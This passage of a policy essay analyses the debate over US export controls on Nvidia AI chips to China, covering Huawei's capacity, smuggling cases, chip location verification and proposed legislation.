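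ITIF also argues that a ban speeds up Huawei's progress. In 2019 the Taiwanese company TSMC was making Huawei's Ascend AI chips. US restrictions then led Huawei to move production to mainland China, where, in ITIF's account, it made better versions. The Council on Foreign Relations casts doubt on that account, noting that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million of the silicon dies for Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024. Huawei's apparent progress at home may therefore have relied heavily on dies made in Taiwan.

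The effect on Chinese customers is easier to believe. Tech Policy Press' *The China chip strategy that is backfiring on America* says that Chinese companies that used to prefer American chips increasingly design their products for Chinese ones, because they can't build a large business on an unreliable supply. Washington's reversals over the H20 must have given them more reason to switch. The reversals also undermine Huang's plan, since few companies will commit to a supplier that the US government may cut off next year.

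Rakesh Kumar, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, goes further than Huang in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025). He argues that advanced chips merely make AI cheaper and that China can save money in other ways, through cheap engineering, a fast-growing electricity supply and skill at connecting weaker chips. Many uses, he says, such as facial recognition and robotics, don't need the best chips. He concludes that the controls have lost America a huge market and barely slowed China.

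"Merely" cheaper is a large concession, because a company with a fixed budget gets less AI if each unit costs more. Kumar's argument against a ban also conflicts with Huang's. If China can manage without Nvidia, selling it Nvidia chips won't make it dependent.

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, also rejects Alperovitch's starting point. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* (November 2026), he argues that AI is an information system with mostly civilian uses, and that its development has no finish line. He says China's government wants its companies to stop buying American chips, so an American ban helps Beijing get what it wants. He compares the controls to Washington's 1990s attempt to restrict cryptography exports, which it abandoned after businesses and civil society revolted. The comparison is weak on enforcement, because very few companies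 can make an advanced chip, whereas anyone can copy encryption software.

### Alperovitch's reply

Alperovitch told ChinaTalk in December 2025 that "chips aren't cocaine," pointing out that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were all developing their own chips and moving away from CUDA. Google had reportedly trained Gemini on its own chips, and Anthropic had trained Claude on Amazon's. CNAS makes the same point, noting that Anthropic began with Nvidia's chips and later moved most of its work to other chips. If American labs can switch away from Nvidia without any political pressure, Chinese labs under orders from Beijing probably can too.

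These examples show that a rich company can leave Nvidia, but not that leaving is as easy as Alperovitch says. He called rewriting software "a trivial task" for AI and predicted that Chinese companies would switch in days or weeks. The American companies took months by his own account, and they moved to chips that Google and Amazon had spent years developing. A Chinese company would move to weaker chips that are in short supply.

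His point about switching also answers Huang's fear that the world will build on Huawei's chips. If developers can easily move software from one chip to another, a DeepSeek model tuned for Huawei's chips does no lasting harm, because its users can move it back. If switching is hard, Huang is right that Washington should worry about which chips Chinese developers learn to use. According to *Jensen Huang Fires Back on China Chip Ban* (2026), Patel told Huang that sales of Teslas and iPhones had not locked in Chinese customers, and asked why chips would. Huang called the assumption that America would lose the market anyway "a losing mindset", which doesn't answer the question.

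Alperovitch's second reply is that China will fund Huawei's development whatever the US does. In a letter to the Wall Street Journal that month, which Gordon Chang quotes in *Trump Hands 21st Century To China*, he predicted that Chinese companies would use Nvidia's chips to train models that could compete with America's while continuing to invest in Huawei's Ascend chips. He expected them to drop Nvidia, "and quickly", once Ascend was good enough.

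ITIF's own figures partly support him. China created state funds for its chip industry worth 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019, both before the controls of October 2022. A third fund, created in 2024, was the largest at 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). Beijing was clearly determined to make its own chips before the controls, though they may have persuaded it to spend more. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. Those examples show that China doesn't need to be provoked into investing, but also that this kind of investment has often succeeded.

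Alperovitch is less convincing when he accuses Huang of hypocrisy. He says that if controls only make rivals innovate, Nvidia should give CUDA to its competitor AMD. But Huang wants to sell chips to China while keeping the technology behind them, as Nvidia does with its American customers.

### Scarce chips and the 13-to-1 ratio

The third reply is that American buyers can't get enough chips, so every chip that goes to China is one they lose. Alperovitch therefore supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority.

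His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, cited a chart from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that put the compute of the United States and its allies at about 13 times China's. If the allied side has 13 units, China has one, and the total supply is fixed, moving one unit to China reduces the ratio to 12 to 2, or 6 to 1. China's compute doubles, while the allied side loses less than 8% of its own. Moving a second unit reduces the ratio to 11 to 3, or less than 4 to 1.

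Almost all of that fall comes from what China gains rather than from scarcity. If Nvidia made an extra unit for China without taking any from American buyers, the ratio would be 13 to 2, or 6.5 to 1, which is nearly as bad for the allies. In December 2025 Huang said that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", according to crypto.news' *Nvidia CEO declines Senate testimony*. Serving American companies first would deal with the shortage but hardly improve the ratio.

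The supply of chips can also grow. In *Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told Patel that the industry can solve shortages of factories, memory and other parts within two or three years if it sees enough demand. Chinese orders would be part of that demand. Alperovitch himself expects Nvidia's American market to shrink as its biggest customers switch to their own chips. That would ease the shortage of Nvidia chips, although the customers' chips would compete for much of the same factory space.

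The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would take about 9% of Nvidia's 2026 output and give China more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028. Actual sales that year were far smaller. If Nvidia sold about 96,000, that was 3% of the number in the calculation. The 600,000 chips reportedly stuck in Hong Kong are better evidence of waste than anything Alperovitch had in 2025, because neither American buyers nor most of the intended Chinese buyers could use them.

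### How far behind Huawei is

A ban can give Huawei the Chinese market only if Huawei has enough good chips to sell. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. It expected the gap to reach 17 times by late 2027. Two chips Huawei planned for 2026, both versions of the Ascend 950, had less processing power on paper than its existing Ascend 910C. Huawei didn't plan to offer anything better than Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027.

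Quantity is a bigger problem for Huawei than quality. The Council assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even under those assumptions, Huawei's total computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. The limited supply also weakens Kumar's claim about connecting weaker chips. Huawei's largest systems may outperform any single Nvidia system, but the Council expected Huawei to make only about 600 of the biggest one by 2027.

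In June 2026, Feith reported that one of the new chips, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022 after three months on sale. He cited an estimate that Huawei would make only 1–2% as much AI computing power as the United States that year. Feith and the Council both favour strict controls, and he took his figures for the performance gap from the Council, so they are not independent sources. But DeepSeek's researchers, who had no reason to exaggerate Nvidia's lead, found that the 910C performed 60% as well as the H100. ITIF had reported in 2025 that analysts expected the 910C to match the H100.

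Huawei's weakness is evidence that the controls work, as Alperovitch says. It also supports Huang's case, because Chinese companies that can't get enough Ascend chips would need Nvidia for years. The Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, a commentary hostile to the controls, says Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. This growth doesn't settle the dispute, because Huawei's sales would rise in a market short of chips even if its products remained poor.

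If DeepSeek released a model that ran best on Huawei's chips, which Huang described as a "horrible outcome", both men could cite it in support of their views. Huang could say that the controls had pushed Chinese developers towards Huawei, and Alperovitch could reply that years of using Nvidia's chips hadn't tied DeepSeek to them.

Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases are better evidence, and they weaken Huang's case. In November 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips, and in January 2026 they discouraged companies from buying the H200, according to Daniel Castro of ITIF in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations had thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips. But Beijing kept limiting imports after Washington offered the H200, which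 suggests that it also wanted to protect Huawei. Feith, however, thinks some officials may have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

Alperovitch predicted this protectionism, but not that it would also keep out most of the chips he was worried about. He had told ChinaTalk that compute, "the one thing they were missing", would now flow into China. But The Information, a technology publication, reported in July 2026 that officials planned to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training models, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference, or running finished models. That plan is close to the strategy he had described in his letter, but on a much smaller scale.

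Castro usefully distinguishes Beijing, which wants Chinese chipmakers to win the market, from Chinese AI companies, which want the best hardware they can get. The companies' orders support him. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that US rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. That is nearly 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October. If Nvidia delivers those cards, it could earn a great deal in China without selling any of the chips Alperovitch most wants to keep out of the country.

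### Chips, machines and leverage

Alperovitch's denial that chip sales create dependence is still hard to reconcile with his plan to use China's dependence on American technology as a threat over Taiwan. He could consistently argue that China needs foreign chips because it can't make enough good ones, and that CUDA has little to do with it. But that wouldn't make cutting off chips a good threat. CNAS compares a chip to a generator, because the manufacturer can't control what it powers once the buyer has it. If Washington stopped sales on the day of an invasion, the chips already in Chinese data centres would keep running, and the war might be over before the next delivery was due.

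Chipmaking equipment offers more leverage. Factories need spare parts and servicing from the companies that made their machines, so losing that support would do increasing damage. But the machines also help China become less dependent. Feith says that finished chips give China computing power now, while equipment gives it the ability to make advanced chips later. Selling more machines would make an American threat to withdraw support stronger for a few years and then weaker, perhaps permanently.

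So the distinction resolves only part of the tension. Washington can threaten to stop servicing the equipment China already has, or to end sales of less advanced equipment, without relying on CUDA. That gives Alperovitch no reason to support selling China better equipment, and he told ChinaTalk that he feared the administration would loosen the equipment controls next.

ITIF opposes broad bans on chips because they push China to make its own, yet it supports a ban on the most advanced lithography machines, even though that pushes China to make its own machines. It argues that "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." It concedes that China may eventually find ways around the ban on machines but thinks the delay is worth having, which is the same argument Alperovitch makes about chips.

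## The controls he proposes and whether they can be enforced

In April 2026 Alperovitch gave Congress two slogans, "don't arm the enemy" and "don't create another Strait of Hormuz". The first covers his proposals for tighter control of AI chips, the machines that make them, smuggling, rented computing power and the copying of American models. The second is about legacy chips, which he fears China could withhold in a crisis.

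By early December Congress was close to passing three bills Alperovitch had praised. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach them to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). He was the last person whose approval congressional leaders needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet voted on the final version of this one.

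### A total ban or an 18-month one

Alperovitch told the committee that Washington should grant no licences for advanced AI chips to China, "period". In the next sentence he recommended the AI Overwatch Act as "a sound framework", although that bill provides for supervising licences, which would be unnecessary if none were granted. As he describes it, the bill would require the government to notify Congress before approving a sale, verify that the chips wouldn't serve the Chinese military, and guarantee that American buyers still had enough chips.

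Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's draft of the defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Faisal says the act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. Sales of the H200, which is one generation older, could still be allowed case by case. If the bill passes this month, the ban could lapse in mid-2028, when Blackwell will probably be an old design too. Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that American companies should be free to sell older generations abroad if the government permits it. A temporary ban on newer chips fits Huang's position at least as well as it fits Alperovitch's.

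The GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority, fared worse. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and it was dropped from the previous year's defence bill. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales contains a mild version of the same idea. Its conditions, published in the Federal Register, limit shipments of a chip to China to half of the shipments of that chip to users in the United States, which is generous for a policy meant to preserve a lead. Exports to China also may not divert factory capacity from American orders.

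Alperovitch supports measures much weaker than the one he wants. Such compromise is common in politics, but it means Congress is not about to test the policy he prefers.

He also suggests that existing law restricts more than officials admit. Section 744.6 of the export regulations forbids Americans to give "support" to certain foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence services. He argues that because Beijing can compel any Chinese company to help its army and spies, selling a chip to any of them might count as forbidden support. The government plainly doesn't read the rule that way, because it licensed H200 sales to Tencent. His demand that nobody sell Tencent any electronics would also need a new rule, because the Pentagon's Section 1260H list, which he relies on, doesn't restrict exports.

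### The machines that make the chips

Alperovitch says controls on finished chips "mean little" if China can buy the equipment to make its own. By his figures, China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $10.7 billion in 2016 to a record $51.1 billion in 2025, while the American share fell from 23% to 9%.

The American share fell even though American sales to China nearly doubled. The share works out at about $2.5 billion of equipment in 2016 and $4.6 billion in 2025, while sales from everywhere else grew more than fivefold, from about $8.2 billion to $46.5 billion. If Washington had stopped every American shipment in 2025 and nobody else had changed anything, China could still have bought 91% of what it did.

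The 9% figure understates American influence. A chip factory needs a machine for every step, so one missing machine can halt production, however little it costs. Import figures also usually go by where a machine was made, which means they don't count as American the machines that companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research build in Singapore and Malaysia. But no American company makes the lithography machines China most wants, which come from ASML in the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron in Japan is a major supplier of other equipment.

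The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to bring their controls into line with Washington's. If diplomacy fails, Alperovitch wants the United States to use the foreign direct product rule to restrict Dutch and Japanese exports itself. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch have a lot to lose. European governments defied similar American pressure over the Soviet pipeline in the 1980s. Washington has more leverage now because ASML's machines contain American parts, but each time it uses that leverage, it gives foreign companies a reason to design machines without those parts.

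In April, Alperovitch wanted Congress to go further than the MATCH Act and control DUV lithography. Huawei had obtained 7-nanometre chips made without EUV machines. A factory can make such chips with DUV by printing a fine pattern in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips. He says nobody should have been surprised, because TSMC had already done this in 2019.

He may get most of this. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an expert commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that the bill would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind. But negotiators softened the rule on servicing, so ASML could maintain restricted machines already in China with American permission, which an earlier draft would have forbidden outright. Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage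 Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, argues that this maintenance matters a great deal, because China's own immersion machines are not ready for production and American and allied servicing is helping China get them ready faster. The effect of the softer rule would depend on how many permits are granted by the administration, which has already approved H200 exports to China.

### The smuggling cases

Alperovitch's evidence that smugglers evade the current rules comes mostly from the Justice Department. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips illegally. They allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand and received nearly $4 million from China to pay for the operation. In December the department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.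 A Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty, and prosecutors charged two other people. The $2.5 billion Super Micro case, which became public in March 2026, allegedly ran through a Southeast Asian front company.

His list also includes a former Google engineer who took more than 2,000 pages about Google's chips and related hardware. In January 2026, a jury convicted the engineer of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Export licences and tracking devices would not have prevented the theft.

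Alperovitch blames the smuggling on weak enforcement and wants the government to rely less on criminal trials, which are slow and require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Civil cases need less evidence and can end in fines, loss of export privileges or exclusion from government contracts. BIS already has much of this power. Under a 2018 law it can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, so he is largely asking for more cases rather than new authority. Fines would worry a large server maker but mean little to a front company, which can close and reopen under another name.

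Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how hard it can be to tell a front company from a genuine start-up. According to McGuire, who draws partly on reporting by the New York Times, its ownership passed to a new Singapore entity about three weeks after the United States barred AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Four days later, in November 2023, it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and finished the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips without a licence, because on paper it was not Chinese. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

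Senators questioned Huang on 3 December about Megaspeed and his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Huang said he believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he said the problem arose after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer manufacturers. He said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

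Huang's admission confirms what Alperovitch had been saying about smuggling, but not its scale. McGuire thinks the hearing's most important purpose was to find out how many chips had reached China, and Huang didn't give a number.

People draw opposite lessons from the affair. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) accuses Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit. Castro prefers targeted enforcement to sweeping new restrictions, which he says could weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors. Castro is right that a government that can't enforce its existing rules gains little by writing more. But violations are easier to prove under a total ban than under case-by-case licensing. If no H200 may legally be in China, finding one there proves that somebody broke the law. Once Washington has licensed some, an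 investigator also has to show that the chip wasn't one of those licensed.

### Timing a chip's replies

Alperovitch's preferred remedy for smuggling is location verification, which he calls the most promising tool available soon. One method uses a trusted server to send the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres and the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

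Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore. A chip that answers a server there in 3 milliseconds is no more than 300 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, which is the distinction needed to detect smuggling along most of the known routes.

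Smugglers can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so they can't make a distant chip look close by tampering with the network. They would have to extract the chip's key and put it in a computer near the server. Doing that for thousands of chips, each with its own key, should be very difficult if the chips store their keys securely. Disconnecting the chips from the internet is much easier. A missing or slow reply might mean smuggling, but it might also mean a bad connection or a customer who keeps sensitive work offline. The method is therefore better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at proving that it was smuggled.

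Alperovitch accepts this limit and describes the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks, as a source of leads for investigators rather than an enforcement mechanism in itself. He published his own design on X in July 2025 and says it needs neither a GPS receiver nor communications hardware inside the chip. A timing-based check can do without both because the server that houses the chip already has a network connection.

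The bill may not lead to location checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections. The department would have up to a year to impose one. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, rightly objects that a company with notice of an inspection can move the evidence, and that nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving unexpectedly. A customer could also show inspectors the right number of chips and ship them elsewhere the next day, which regular location checks would catch.

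In August 2025, Nvidia objected to a related idea, saying that "kill switches and backdoors" in its chips would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Alperovitch replies that the bill requires no kill switch and wouldn't stop a chip from working, wherever it is. A chip can sign a message without giving anyone the power to turn it off. Any extra software might contain a flaw, but Nvidia has since accepted that risk by building its own tracking tool.

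The tool, Fleet Intelligence, uses reply times and other data from servers to track chips' locations, and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). CNAS's median estimate of the number smuggled to China in 2024 alone was 140,000. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer companies that rent out AI chips, so the rule would apply to firms like Megaspeed, but Nvidia gave no start date. A front company also has a strong incentive to break a promise to run the software. A legal requirement, with checks built into the chip, would be harder to evade.

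Huang warned senators that some customers and countries might not accept the technology. They could reasonably ask what else an American company might learn about their data centres. Publishing the code and letting a local body run the timing servers would help address that concern. Some buyers might still prefer an untracked Chinese chip, but Huawei can't yet make enough for China, let alone for export. The risk of losing foreign customers will grow if Huawei makes more chips.

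### Chips China rents and models it copies

A chip in a Malaysian data centre can pass every location check while a company in Beijing uses it over the internet. Alperovitch gave Congress the example of ByteDance, which planned to get Blackwell computing power in Malaysia through a Singapore cloud company. He wants cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and to refuse Chinese companies that want to train models.

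A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further in some respects. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is part of an American company. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

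The licence requirement for particular countries may prove more useful than the one for Chinese customers. A company like Megaspeed can hide its Chinese connections, but it can't easily hide that it is in Singapore, which is now enough to require a licence. Smugglers could still move to an unlisted country, though. McGuire also notes a gap inside the United States, where suppliers can still sell AI chips to Chinese-owned companies without a licence. One such company, the American affiliate of the blacklisted server maker Inspur, was a primary supplier to Megaspeed.

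BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) introduced what became known as the AI diffusion rule, which would have covered nearly the whole world. It would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import and controlled the export of some closed AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. Global limits would have left smugglers fewer countries to route chips through, but they would also have restricted many friendly countries that had done nothing wrong. Eighteen months later, the November rule restores part of that coverage in places where diversion had already become a problem.

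Chinese developers can also learn from American models without controlling any chips. Alperovitch wants the FBI to work with AI companies to stop distillation through networks of fake accounts that send a model millions of queries. He also wants whoever pays for the accounts to be prosecuted. The FBI could reach American middlemen this way, but it is unlikely to reach a lab in Hangzhou. The AI companies can close accounts themselves, but a careful distiller's accounts look much like those of ordinary customers.

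### Legacy chips and retaliation

Alperovitch's last proposal concerns legacy chips, the cheap chips used in cars, appliances and weapons. He says China aims to supply 80% of its own market and 56% of the world's by 2030, and already has more chipmaking capacity than Taiwan or South Korea. He argues that if China came to dominate legacy chips, it could retaliate against the controls he recommends. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

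Beijing has shown that it can do this. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory. Nexperia's chips are simple and cheap, but carmakers can't finish cars without them, and some, such as Honda, had to cut production.

Alperovitch proposes tariffs on Chinese chips inside finished products and a monitoring system to give early warning of overcapacity. An ordinary chip tariff misses most of these chips because they enter the country already installed. If a $500 dishwasher contained $5 of Chinese chips, a 50% component tariff would add $2.50. The shopper would barely notice, but the manufacturer would have a reason to choose another supplier. The main burden would be paperwork, since importers would have to trace every chip in every appliance, and many don't know where their chips come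 from.

In December 2025 the US Trade Representative concluded that China's chip policies were unfair, but set the resulting new tariff at zero for the first 18 months. Even with a high tariff, building enough new factories outside China would take years. Controls on chips and machines can provoke Beijing immediately, so Alperovitch's programme would leave the United States exposed to retaliation for several years before it offered much protection.
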